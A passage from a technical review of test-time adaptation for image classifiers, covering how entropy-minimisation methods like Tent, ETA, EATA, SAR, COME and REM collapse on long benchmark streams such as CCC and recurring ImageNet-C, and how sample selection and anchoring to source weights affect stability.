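Neither account predicts how many steps a given stream allows before accuracy starts to fall. *The Entropy Enigma* reports only that the peak comes at different times for different data. ETA passes its peak within a few hundred steps on some ImageNet corruptions, while Press and colleagues found that Tent had not collapsed on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million images. Short tests on CIFAR-10-C are therefore weak evidence of stability elsewhere. In one such test, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no downward trend over 256 batches, and Tent did 2 points better on Gaussian noise the second time it appeared.

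The effect also depends on the network. When Ma and colleagues ran Tent on the ImageNet-C corruptions, a ResNet-50 averaged 40.0% accuracy if its weights were reset before each corruption and 31.2% if it carried them over, slightly below the 31.5% it achieved with fixed weights. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, carrying the weights over raised accuracy from 53.1% to 58.6%, compared with 38.8% with fixed weights.

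The type of corruption also affects how well entropy minimisation works. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 1.48% on fog to 69.80% on brightness. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace such differences to the model's predictions before the first update. On severe fog, their unadapted model labelled 25.5% of images "geyser", although that class makes up only 0.2% of them. After Tent, the share was 99.3%. On medium Gaussian noise, the most frequently predicted class had only 0.3% of the predictions after adaptation, up from 0.2% before. Tent also learned successfully from wrong answers alone on this corruption, and the even spread of predictions after adaptation fits the idea that scattered errors do less harm.

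An initial skew does not always grow, though. Nielen and colleagues also adapted a tumour classifier to tissue images from other hospitals, where about half of the images showed no tumour. At one hospital, adaptation reduced the share of images labelled "normal" from 62.8% to 52.4%, but at another it raised the share from 85.0% to 100%. Somewhere between these cases, adaptation stops correcting the skew and starts amplifying it, but the paper gives no formula for where.

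An experiment by Nielen and colleagues supports their explanation. They gave images less weight in the loss the more often the model was predicting their class. With this change, the initial skew on fog faded by about the 400th batch, whereas ordinary Tent was by then concentrating its predictions on one class.

For the last part of this process, Kang and Guo prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is at least exp(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. The bound is 61% when L is 0.5 and 90% when L is 0.1, and approaches 100% as the entropy goes to zero. The result assumes that the model already gives every image the same answer, so it explains why such a model becomes more certain, but not how a class grows from a quarter of the predictions to all of them.

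The closest thing to a formula for the timing comes from language models that learn by agreeing with their own majority vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a model with N problems, each with two possible answers. Training makes the favourite answer to each problem more certain, while parameters shared by all problems can build up a common push towards one answer. With three votes per problem, this push feeds on itself as long as the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79, and dies away once they are more extreme. More problems mean slower progress on each, which gives the common push more time to grow. It wins when N exceeds roughly

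N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the sharing, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident.

Tent is similar in that all images share the same scale and shift parameters, but the formula doesn't carry over directly, because a test stream brings new images instead of repeating a fixed set of problems. When Ding trained a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, which supports the mechanism. The formula still has limits in its own setting, where forecasts based on the network's initial state ranked the runs by risk but matched the outcomes no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

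## How is collapse measured on long test streams?

Nobody can yet predict when a model's accuracy will start to fall, so researchers let the model adapt to a long stream of images, without seeing their labels, and use the labels to track its accuracy. The result depends heavily on the stream. ETA, for instance, looked stable on the usual test in 2022 but averaged about 1% accuracy on a longer one.

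### Concatenated ImageNet-C

The usual test, called concatenated ImageNet-C, runs a model through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another. Tent fell below the source model on this test. With 50,000 images per corruption, the stream has 750,000 images, or about 11,700 steps at a batch size of 64. Press and colleagues found that it gave misleading or unclear results for methods other than Tent. ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy with no sign of decline, against 18.0% for the source model. CoTTA was losing accuracy but still finished above the source model, so the test couldn't show whether its accuracy would level off or keep falling.

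The corruptions also differ widely in difficulty. *DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unadapted vision transformer had an error of 26.4% on changed brightness and 91.4% on changed contrast. If accuracy drops partway through such a stream, the model may be deteriorating, or the contrast images may have begun. The order of the corruptions matters too. SLR, a method with an entropy-like loss, averaged 12.4% over ten orders, with a spread of 7.7 points. The corruption also changes abruptly between one image and the next, whereas dusk falls slowly and dust takes weeks to settle on a lens.

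One way to account for uneven difficulty is to test a model on the same corruption twice, at different points in the stream. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* does this on CIFAR-10-C with EATA, a version of ETA that penalizes moving away from the source weights. After 160 batches of other corruptions, EATA's accuracy on Gaussian noise and motion blur was within 0.1 points of its initial accuracy on each. But the stream had only about 2% as many batches as concatenated ImageNet-C.

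### How CCC is built

Press and colleagues designed Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to be longer, more even in difficulty and smoother. Each image receives two corruptions, applied one after the other, each with its own severity. CCC has 21 severities, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, compared with five in ImageNet-C, so one corruption can fade out while another fades in.

To keep the difficulty constant, the researchers first measured how hard the images are for 210 ordered pairs of corruptions, each with 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of severities. They applied every combination to 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, which classified 463 million corrupted images in total. This produced a grid of accuracies for each pair, and a transition from one corruption to the other is a path across that grid. An algorithm picks the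 path whose average accuracy is closest to a target of 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard).

For example, one transition in CCC-Medium goes from zoom blur alone to snow alone. The starting severity of the blur is chosen to keep the ResNet-50's accuracy near 17%. Each step along the path either lowers the blur's severity by 0.25 or raises the snow's by 0.25. At each point, the program draws perhaps 2,000 photographs from the validation set, crops and flips them at random, and applies the blur and then the snow. The transition ends when the blur reaches zero, and the next one goes from snow to a third corruption.

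Suppose the blur starts at severity 4.5 and the snow ends at 3.75. The path then has 18 moves down and 15 moves up, so it passes through 34 points, about the average for CCC-Medium. At 2,000 images per point, the transition takes 68,000 images, or roughly 1,060 steps.

CCC also has a faster version with 1,000 images per point and a slower one with 5,000. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of the corruptions make 27 runs. Each run has 7.5 million images (about 117,000 steps), ten times as many as concatenated ImageNet-C.

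Besides their accuracy targets, the three levels differ in how their corruptions change and how many types they include. Every path in CCC-Hard has 41 points, the maximum, so each corruption fades from severity 5 to zero while the next rises from zero to 5. According to Lim and colleagues, CCC-Easy uses only four types of corruption (three kinds of noise, and contrast), while CCC-Medium uses 13 and CCC-Hard 14. A method that avoids collapse only on CCC-Easy may benefit from less variety as well as milder damage.

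### What CCC showed in 2023

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Press and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50. None of these methods resets the whole model, though CoTTA restores 0.1% of its weights to their source values at each step.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
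| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

CoTTA and ETA were much more accurate than the source model on concatenated ImageNet-C but much less accurate on CCC-Medium, where ETA's accuracy was close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Three other methods with different losses, including SLR, were less accurate than the source model at all three CCC levels.

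EATA was the exception, and on CCC-Medium it came within 4 points of a model that Press and colleagues reset at intervals. But its success depended on the network. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, EATA was more accurate than the source model on concatenated ImageNet-C (44.4% against 40.1%) but less accurate on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%).

Newer methods can still fail this test. PALM, a 2025 method that adjusts its own learning rates, averaged 0.7% accuracy on CCC-Medium when Lim and colleagues ran it.

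The source model's accuracy is a lenient threshold for collapse in networks with batch normalisation. Re-measuring the batch statistics alone adds about ten points on CCC-Medium, so a method can lose most of that gain and still not count as collapsed. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, SAR, an entropy method with a built-in reset trigger, averaged 22.3% on CCC. The source model averaged 16.8% and batch statistics alone gave 27.3%, so SAR's learned updates lowered accuracy. The threshold is even more lenient on CCC-Hard, where a model passes if it gets more than about 1.5% of images right.

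Averages over a whole run also don't show when a model fails. In Lim and colleagues' version of the experiment, ETA averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, much better than in the 2023 test and slightly above the source model. The figure varied by 6.9 points between runs, and such an average could come from a model that did well early and collapsed later.

Hoang and colleagues instead reported errors for successive stretches of about 6,700 steps. RoTTA's error on CCC was 85% in the second stretch, compared with 83% for the source model, and reached 100% by the sixth. A stream as short as concatenated ImageNet-C would have ended during the second stretch, when RoTTA was only two points worse than the source model.

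### Streams that return to the same conditions

Hoang and colleagues based their recurring streams on settings where conditions repeat, such as a surveillance camera that records similar lighting every day. The model goes through the full sequence of corruptions in a data set 20 times. Each pass, or visit, contains the same corruptions, so harder conditions can't explain a rise in error from one visit to the next.

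The streams are also correlated, meaning that a few classes dominate each batch. The researchers created this correlation with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a whole into random shares. The smaller its parameter δ, the more the images of one class bunch together.

The table shows the error, in percent, at selected visits. The TRIBE method adds the fixed source model to the usual teacher and student.

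| Method and data | Source model | Visit 1 | Visit 3 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 15 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 38.2 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| RoTTA, ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 60.4 | 65.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| TRIBE, ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

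In all four rows, the error starts well below the source model's. RoTTA's error on ImageNet-C fell over the first three visits but was higher than the source model's by the seventh, so a test that ended after three visits would have wrongly suggested that RoTTA keeps improving with experience. TRIBE's error rose by at most about three points per visit until the tenth, then jumped from 79.8% to 96.5% in two visits, so a slow decline doesn't guarantee that performance will keep declining slowly.

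On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE had the lowest error of the methods tested, and its error rose only from 15.3% to 18.0% over 20 visits. Hoang and colleagues exposed its weakness by extending the stream to 40 visits. They also found that shuffling the corruptions within each visit made no real difference to RoTTA's decline.

The correlation between classes matters more. The CoTTA paper repeated its corruptions ten times with the classes well mixed and found no problem. On Hoang and colleagues' correlated version of CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA had an error of 82.2% on the first visit, almost twice that of the source model. Its error then rose only to 89.3%, so most of the added error arose because CoTTA handled correlated batches poorly from the start, and little came from build-up over later visits. The build-up was clearer on CIFAR-100-C, where CoTTA's error rose from 53.4% on the first visit to 97.6% on the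 last, against 46.5% for the source model.

Recurring streams and CCC can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. Sójka and colleagues also repeated ImageNet-C 20 times, but without sorting the images by class. With batches of 64, CoTTA was the best method they tested, with 52.8% accuracy against the source model's 18.0%. On CCC, its accuracy was 8.3%, against 16.8% for the source model. One possible reason is that CoTTA updates all its weights and sees the recurring stream's images 20 times, so it may partly memorise them. CCC differs in other ways too, so this comparison can't show whether memorisation explains the difference.

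CoTTA's good result also depended on the batch size. With batches of 10, its accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream was 3.8%. Smaller batches give noisier statistics, and batches of 10 require 6.4 times as many updates as batches of 64 for the same number of images. A stream's length in images is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

A model may be forgetting even while its accuracy stays high. Sójka and colleagues tracked the *negative flip rate*, the share of images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. CoTTA's rate kept rising with each repetition, although its accuracy was still high. They took this as a warning that the model could eventually collapse on a longer stream. In a related test, a version of CoTTA with a slower teacher did better than one with a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100.

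The length of a stream with "20 visits" also varies between papers. On CIFAR-10-C, 20 visits to 15 corruptions with 10,000 images each make 3 million images. Lim and colleagues' recurring stream uses four ImageNet-C corruptions with 5,000 images each, so its 20 visits make 400,000 images, just over half the length of concatenated ImageNet-C. They measured ETA's accuracy on this stream as 30.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the last. On the much longer CCC-Hard, they measured an average accuracy of 0.3%.

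### Streams with random durations

Both CCC and the recurring streams change on a regular schedule. A car on a mountain road might instead pass through sunshine, a tunnel, valley fog and a short shower, each for a different length of time. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *continual dynamic change* (CDC). They again use a Dirichlet distribution, this time to divide the stream among domains. A small δ gives each domain one long block, much as in the usual test, while a large δ makes the domains alternate quickly and unpredictably.

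Zhang and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C with δ set to 1, keeping each method's settings from the regular test. Tent's error rose from 51.0% to 57.1%, above the source model's 55.8%. The error of ViDA, a stronger method that adds trainable parameters, rose from 43.4% to 52.1%. They give several reasons: a method with many parameters may not have time to learn a domain that appears only briefly, later updates may overwrite what it learned, and updates suited to one domain may be harmful in the next. Their method, DPCore, stores separate adjustments for different domains, and its error rose by only 2.2 points.

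This design can expose a method that relies on long, uniform blocks, but it doesn't by itself test endurance. Lim and colleagues applied CDC to their recurring stream. With δ at 1, ETA's accuracy peaked at 36.2% on the fourth visit and had fallen only about one point, to 35.1%, by the twentieth, though this stream was also fairly short.

Another version of CCC keeps each corruption for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. This version was not harder in general. In the one random order reported, ETA's accuracy on CCC-Easy hardly changed (43.5% on the original and 43.2% on the new version). On CCC-Hard, the accuracy of ROID, which keeps mixing the source weights into the adapting model, rose from 9.6% to 16.5%. The random timing mattered more for methods that have their own schedule. Resetting ROID at fixed intervals helped on the original CCC-Hard but lowered its accuracy by half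 a point on the new version.

### Natural images and other kinds of change

Synthetic corruption allows long tests without new labeling, because the labels of the original photographs still apply. But the tests have to reuse photographs. CCC draws 7.5 million images per run from a validation set of 50,000, so each photograph appears about 150 times, with different crops and corruptions. In 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C, each photograph appears 300 times. A real camera keeps recording new scenes, and its consecutive frames resemble each other far more than randomly drawn photographs do.

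Some long tests use images without artificial corruption. DomainNet-126 has photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches in 126 classes. Hoang and colleagues took a model trained on the photographs and ran it through the other three domains 20 times. RoTTA's error rose from 44.3% to 85.3%, compared with 45.3% for the source model, so the slow decline can occur without synthetic noise and blur.

Sójka and colleagues found more mixed results for Tent. Over 20 repetitions with batches of 64, it averaged 18.4% accuracy on DomainNet-126, far below the source model's 54.7%. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it about matched the source model (36.4% against 36.2%). With batches of 10, it collapsed on ImageNet-R too, to 17.4%.

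Real driving weather is closer to the intended use than these streams, which still repeat a limited set of images and include shifts from photographs to sketches that a deployed camera wouldn't encounter. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes street scenes and tested them on ACDC, which has street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The models assigned a class to every pixel and were scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better. The source model scored 56.7. Over three rounds with random durations, Tent scored 56.6, 54.8 and 53.4, while CoTTA scored 58.0, 57.3 and 56.5. CoTTA's average over the three rounds was above the source model's score, but its third-round score was slightly below it.

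Three rounds are too few to show whether these declines would level off or speed up. Longer natural tests are hard to make because someone has to label the images. When Press and colleagues built CCC, the real video data sets they considered had clips of only 10 to 20 seconds. None of the studies above follows a real camera continuously over weeks or months.

All these tests also keep the meaning of the classes fixed. The survey by Maharana and colleagues covers only *covariate shift*, a change in the appearance of the inputs. It distinguishes this from *label shift*, in which some classes become more or less common, and *concept shift*, in which the right answer for the same input changes. Correlated streams change the mix of classes from batch to batch, but the classes remain balanced over the whole stream. These streams therefore don't test how an adapting traffic classifier handles a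 lasting change in class frequencies, such as when a city permanently replaces half of its buses with trams.

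## Does choosing which samples to learn from prevent collapse?

Not learning from images with unreliable-looking predictions has not kept models from collapsing on long streams. ETA skips such images, and it still collapsed on the harder CCC streams. Skipping them should work if a minority of bad images does most of the harm, and on short streams they do cause a good part of it.

### Which inputs do the most damage

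*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu et al., 2023) examines three conditions in which Tent fails: batches of one image, streams sorted by class, and batches that mix several corruptions. All three distort the mean and standard deviation that batch normalisation measures. A single image gives a poor estimate of both. A batch of only buses gives the statistics of buses, so subtracting the mean may remove some of what distinguishes a bus from a car. If half the images in a batch are foggy and half are noisy, the combined statistics fit neither group.

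Some networks instead use group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics within each image, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them. The table shows Tent's percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network | Source model | Tent, one image per batch | Tent, sorted by class | Tent, mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
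| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 16.5 |

With batch normalisation, Tent was almost useless in all three conditions. It worked adequately with the vision transformer in two of them. But the ResNet-50 with group normalisation collapsed in all three, so batch statistics can't be the only cause of these failures.

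To find another cause, Niu and colleagues tracked the size of this ResNet-50's gradient, which determines how far an update moves the weights, on images with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity, the model ended up giving every image the same label. As this began, the gradient suddenly grew, then shrank almost to zero. At medium severity, the model worked well and the gradient stayed in a steady range. They concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients that disrupt the model's adaptation. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with batches of one image, where a few early images had a very high loss and the model soon predicted one class for everything.

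Timing alone doesn't show that these images cause the collapse. A more direct test is to limit their influence, for example by capping the size of the gradient. When Niu and colleagues tried this on one corruption, the adapted model barely outperformed the source model with a tight cap and collapsed with a looser one. Gradient sizes also differ between networks and corruptions, so no single cap suits them all. An entropy limit is easier to set because the range of entropy depends only on the number of classes. Many images with large gradients also have high entropy, so an entropy limit removes those images.

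### ETA's two tests

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced ETA, partly to save computation by learning from fewer images. The model learns only from images that pass two tests.

The entropy test requires that

H(p) < 0.4 × ln 1000 ≈ 2.76

for a model with 1,000 classes, whose maximum entropy is 6.91. Suppose the model gives "school bus" a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among ten other classes. The entropy is 1.84, so the image passes. If the model spreads the rest over all 999 other classes, the entropy is 4.15 and the image fails, although "school bus" still has 50%. As Seto and colleagues write the rule, an image that passes also gets a weight of exp(2.76 − H). This is about 2.5 for the first image and would be 5.8 for one with an entropy of 1, so confident predictions count for more.

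The similarity test compares the prediction p with m, a running average of the predictions used in earlier updates. The image passes if

cos(p, m) = Σ_c p_c m_c / (‖p‖ ‖m‖) < d

where d is a preset limit. Suppose the road camera's running average is 0.6 for car, 0.2 for bus and 0.2 for truck. A new prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a similarity of 0.94, while a prediction of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 has a similarity of 0.37. If d is 0.5, the model skips the apparent car and learns from the apparent bus. The test therefore holds back classes that already dominate the updates.

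Neither test checks whether a prediction is correct. If the model confidently mistakes a car for a bus, the image passes both tests and is treated as a useful rare example. The tests remove low-confidence mistakes, but confirmation bias makes the model confident in those mistakes.

The entropy limit also stays fixed while the model changes. In the ETA paper's tests on Gaussian noise, limits between 0.4 and 0.5 times ln 1000 worked best. Lower limits left too few images to learn from, and higher ones let in images that produced harmful gradients. But entropy minimisation makes predictions more confident, so more images fall below the limit over time, whether or not the predictions have improved. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) therefore uses the average entropy of each batch as the limit. This always excludes the less certain part of the batch,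 but if the model has collapsed, the more certain part is mostly wrong too.

*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better entropy limit would prevent collapse. They ran Tent on images with severe snow and tuned the limit so that the model learned only from a chosen share of low-entropy images. Accuracy still rose briefly and then fell.

Filtering also has drawbacks. Seto and colleagues point out that it slows adaptation by leaving few updates early on, and that it may exclude some classes more than others. Their method, REALM, keeps high-entropy images but reduces their influence gradually, and they report better accuracy than with earlier methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Tent also improved when it learned only from initially misclassified images, which suggests that uncertain images can be useful.

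### Sharpness-aware updates

Some images with low entropy still have large gradients, and ETA's entropy test lets them through. SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues propose, keeps that test and tries to make the model less sensitive to the images that pass. Instead of the entropy at the current weights θ, it minimises the highest entropy within a small distance ρ of them:

max E(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

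Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAR approximates it in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at θ.
2. Move the weights temporarily uphill to θ + ρ g/‖g‖. With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the move is (0.03, 0.04).
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
4. Return to θ and use the second gradient for the actual update.

This favours flat regions, where a small change in the weights hardly affects the entropy, so one bad update should do less harm. The table gives average accuracy (%) on streams sorted by class, to show what each part contributed. The last row adds a rule that restores the source weights when entropy becomes suspiciously low.

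| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| + entropy test | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| + sharpness-aware updates | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| + restoring the source weights | 37.0 | 58.2 |

The entropy test added 7.1 points on one network and 5.5 on the other, so high-entropy images cause some of the damage. But even with the test and sharpness-aware updates combined, the vision transformer was only about 20% accurate on snow and frost. Restoring the source weights raised this to almost 50%, so in the hardest cases the reset recovered accuracy that selection had failed to preserve.

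SAR has also given very different results on similar streams. When Zhang, Bian and colleagues ran a vision transformer through the 15 corruptions without resetting it between them, SAR's accuracy fell from 52.0% on the first corruption to 0.1% on the tenth. Its average accuracy was 30.4%, against 39.8% for the source model. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) ran the same sequence in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* and found no collapse. SAR averaged 54.8% accuracy, against 44.2% for the source model. The two tests used source models with different accuracies and different batch sizes (64 and 50 images).

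*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a later version, SAR², which also regularises the model's features. SAR² stores a typical feature vector for each class and uses these vectors to discourage redundant and uneven features.

### Balanced memory banks

If a batch contains only buses, a filter can remove some of them but can't add cars. In 2022, the papers that introduced NOTE and LAME drew attention to this problem by showing that methods that worked on well-mixed streams could do worse than the source model on correlated ones.

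NOTE keeps a small memory of images with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class, and adapts to the memory instead of the incoming batch. If the memory is full and holds three cars, two buses and a truck, the next truck to arrive replaces one of the cars. RoTTA, from 2023, keeps a similar memory but also favours recent images and confident predictions.

LAME adjusts only the output probabilities, so that similar images in a batch tend to get the same label. Because the weights don't change, errors can't build up in them, but the model can't learn from the stream either. On well-mixed ImageNet-C images, Zhang, Bian and colleagues measured 38.7% accuracy for LAME and 39.8% for the source model.

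Lim and colleagues tested RoTTA on concatenated ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 29.1% with well-mixed classes and 29.7% with correlated classes, so the correlation did no harm. But ETA, which has no memory, scored 43.6% in both cases. Stricter sorting is much more damaging. When Niu and colleagues tested EATA with batch normalisation on streams in full class order, its accuracy was 0.9%.

A balanced memory doesn't prevent slow collapse, as RoTTA's decline on the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream showed. On CCC-Easy, where the classes are well mixed, Lim and colleagues measured 2.3% accuracy for RoTTA and 33.9% for the source model. One weakness is that the memory sorts images by predicted class. If the model starts misclassifying trucks as buses, those trucks take up places meant for buses, and the memory gets no new images labelled "truck".

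Storing images can also help when they arrive one at a time. On one run of CCC-Easy, ROID had an accuracy of 16.9% with batches of four and 0.1% with batches of two. Lim and colleagues found that when images were processed singly, the accuracy of all the continual methods was close to that of random guessing. They suggest collecting images until there are enough for a larger batch, which delays the updates but doesn't have to delay the predictions.

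### COME: leaving room for uncertainty

Because filtering didn't stop the decline, Zhang, Bian and colleagues changed the loss itself. Besides the classes, COME gives the model an extra option, "uncertain". For K classes with scores z, it defines

S = Σ_c exp(z_c),  b_c = (exp(z_c) − 1) / S,  u = K / S

where b_c is the belief in class c and u is the uncertainty. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one, and COME minimises their entropy. The earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 give beliefs of 0.57 for car, 0.15 for bus and 0.01 for truck, and an uncertainty of 0.27. In principle, the model can now lower its loss on a confusing image by becoming more uncertain.

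In practice, "car" is already ahead of "uncertain", so the update would still favour "car". COME therefore also prevents each update from lowering the loss just by scaling up all the scores. In a test with Tent, this constraint accounted for most of the gain in average accuracy. The new entropy alone gave 52.7%, against 52.8% for ordinary entropy, while the constraint alone gave 60.9% and both together gave 61.2%. Combining them made a larger difference to the worst result, which was 25.5% with the constraint alone and 51.7% with both.

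The paper also proves an upper limit on the model's confidence. If the uncertainty stays within δ of the source model's uncertainty u₀, the highest class probability is at most

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u₀ − δ)))

In the example above, with δ = 0, this limit is 99.997%, which hardly restrains the model. It also doesn't stop the model from giving every image the same label. During each update, the code holds the size of the scores at its current value rather than the source model's, so the scores can still grow over many updates.

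### REM: ranking predictions by difficulty

REM, proposed by Han and colleagues, compares a vision transformer's predictions on the same image with different amounts hidden, for example 0%, 10% and 20%. It hides the parts that the model attends to most. Hiding more of the object usually makes predictions less accurate and raises their entropy.

REM's loss has two parts. A consistency loss pulls the prediction for a more heavily masked image towards the prediction for a less masked one, which serves as a fixed pseudo-label. A ranking loss applies when the entropies are in the wrong order:

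max(0, H_less − H_more + margin)

The tests on continual streams used a margin of zero. If the full image has an entropy of 1.2 and the masked one 1.5, the ranking loss is zero. If the full image has an entropy of 1.6 instead, the loss is 0.1 and the update lowers that entropy. The model therefore gets no direct reward for becoming more confident once the full image has the lower entropy.

On the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, REM averaged 39.2% error, compared with 51.0% for Tent and 35.7% for a model that learned from the true labels. REM also did well where Tent failed, with an accuracy of 65.5% on single images and 62.4% on mixed corruptions.

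However, REM's loss doesn't rule out Tent's trivial solution. If the model is completely certain that every image, masked or not, is a car, both parts of the loss are zero, their lowest possible value. REM may just make this solution harder to reach.

### Results on long streams

Lim and colleagues ran these methods on CCC in 2026. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine runs per level.

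| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.32 |
| ETA with COME | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| EATA with COME | 46.7 | 36.6 | 0.8 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| Source model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ETA | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |

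Adding COME to ETA lowered its average over the three levels from 20.9% to 2.35%. SAR stayed above the source model but below re-measured batch statistics alone, as in the tests by Sójka and colleagues.

Lim and colleagues tested SAR and COME on a ResNet-50, but SAR is meant for networks without batch normalisation, and the main tests of COME used a vision transformer. The results therefore don't show how COME would do on CCC with a vision transformer. COME also raised EATA's average accuracy from 41.6% to 45.1% on another stream tested by Lim and colleagues, which repeated four styles of image 20 times. But a failure on a long stream is still relevant, because Zhang, Bian and colleagues present COME as a simple replacement for entropy in existing methods and include lifelong adaptation among its uses.

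The defence is weaker for REM, because Han and colleagues designed it for continual adaptation and Lim and colleagues tested it on the type of network it was built for. REM was the most accurate method they tested on a vision transformer at the two easier levels of CCC. On CCC-Hard, its accuracy averaged 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Eight of the nine runs ended between 3.8% and 10.7%, below the source model, while the ninth reached 38.5%, higher than any other method reached on any CCC-Hard run. REM can therefore adapt to severe damage, but it usually collapsed on these streams.

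Selection also can't explain why EATA did so much better than ETA on CCC-Medium, because both use the same two tests to select samples. The only difference is EATA's penalty for moving away from the source weights.

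## Does pulling weights back to the source model prevent collapse?

EATA's penalty is a form of *anchoring*, which holds an adapting model close to the source model. CoTTA and ROID also anchor the model at each step. CoTTA resets a few weights to their source values, while ROID moves all the weights slightly towards their source values. On average, all three rules shrink a weight's distance from θ0 by a small fraction at every step. Anchoring can keep a model stable for much longer, but each of the three methods has performed worse than the source model on at least one long stream.

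### EATA's penalty

EATA minimises the entropy of its selected images plus a penalty:

β Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_{0,i})²

The sum covers the scale and shift parameters, which are the only weights EATA changes. The number β sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ω_i is the importance of weight i. The penalty therefore restricts important weights more than the others.

The importance ω_i estimates the weight's *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. In EATA, the method from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, the source model labels a set of images with its own top predictions. For each image, EATA computes the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight and squares it, then averages the squares over all the images. If two images give derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1,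 the importance is (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05. If they give 0.02 and 0.01, it is 0.00025. EATA computes these values once, before adaptation, and keeps them fixed.

For ImageNet, the paper uses a β of 2,000 and a learning rate of 0.00025. Leaving out momentum, each step then reduces a weight's distance from its source value by the fraction

2 × 0.00025 × 2,000 × ω = ω

In the example, the first weight loses 5% of its distance from its source value at each step, and the second loses 0.025%. If the entropy loss kept pushing both weights by the same small amount per step, the first would stop at a distance of 20 times that amount and the second at 4,000 times. A long run of wrong predictions can therefore still move the less important weights a long way.

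### Which images determine the importance

The images for this calculation should resemble the training data. The EATA paper proposes selecting them from the test stream with a detector for unusual inputs, and finds that 500 are enough. But Press and colleagues point out that the official code uses clean images from the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet-C and CCC are made from the same photographs, and a deployed model would not have clean copies of the corrupted images it receives. Press and colleagues therefore computed the importance values from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream.

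This choice probably also changes the strength of the penalty. If the source model gives a clean car a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to the "car" score has magnitude 0.01. For a foggy car with a probability of 0.66, it is 0.34. The importance depends on the squares of these derivatives, so uncertain predictions tend to produce larger importance values. With the same β, EATA would penalize weight changes more strongly when it computes importance from corrupted images.

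### Finding the right strength

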